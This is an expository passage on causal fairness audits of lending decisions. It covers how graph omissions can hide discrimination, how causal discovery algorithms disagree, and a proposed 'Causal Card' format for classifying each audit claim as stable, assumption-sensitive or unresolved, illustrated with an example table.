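Committing to a graph doesn't make it correct. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 loan applicants and built direct discrimination by gender into the decisions. With the correct graph, disallowed paths changed 43% of decisions by their measure. When they left out the arrow from gender to the decision, the figure fell to 1.2% and the audit missed the discrimination. A lender could therefore commit to a graph that leaves out such an arrow and pass every later audit that uses it.

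They also tested the measure on 1,000 German credit records, where it gave 20% for the direct path, compared with a gap of 8.7 points in approval rates. They conclude that simple group comparisons understate the harm. But the 20% counts every decision that changes, in either direction, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel out in the approval gap.

Zanna and colleagues are more concerned with how people use the result. Their principle of *causal humility* requires auditors to disclose the assumptions and omissions that matter, leave their conclusions open to challenge from other plausible causal accounts, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match the strength of any action to the evidence, taking account of what is at stake. In particular, auditors who fail to show that a system is unfair under one graph should not claim that it is fair.

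Three causal discovery algorithms gave different results on the Adult income data. One found a direct path from sex to income and several indirect ones. Another found the direct path from sex but no path from race. The third, FCI, found a fully directed path only from marital status. An auditor who ran just one of these algorithms could have reported its result as a finding.

Zanna and colleagues propose a document called a *Causal Card* to record such problems. It has six parts and classifies each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. Classifying single claims instead of a whole graph is helpful because a report can then treat two effects in the same model differently. Zanna and colleagues have not yet tested whether auditors or managers would use the cards as intended. The following original example applies the format to the lending audit, with library records as W and newsletter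 reading as Z.

| Part of the card | Effect along A → M → Y | Effect along A → L → M → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and claim | Approval of personal loans; group membership lowers or raises approvals through savings alone | Approval of personal loans; group membership affects approvals through credit history and then savings |
| Causal graph | Financial caution is a hidden cause of credit history and savings | The same |
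| Main assumptions and omissions | Among equally cautious people, library records are unrelated to group membership and credit history; newsletter reading is not a model input; cross-world independence | The same, plus an assumption about how L(0) and L(1) are related |
| Stability | −4 points; zero if group 1 is 10 points more likely to return books on time at the same level of caution | Size depends on the relation between L(0) and L(1), which no data can show |
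| Status | Assumption-sensitive | Unresolved |
| Response | Look for a second W before reaching a verdict | Report a range if the assumptions support one |

The 10-point figure may be the most useful entry for a regulator, because someone without access to the model or the loan files could compare it with what is known about library use in the two groups to judge whether the reported effect is likely to be real.
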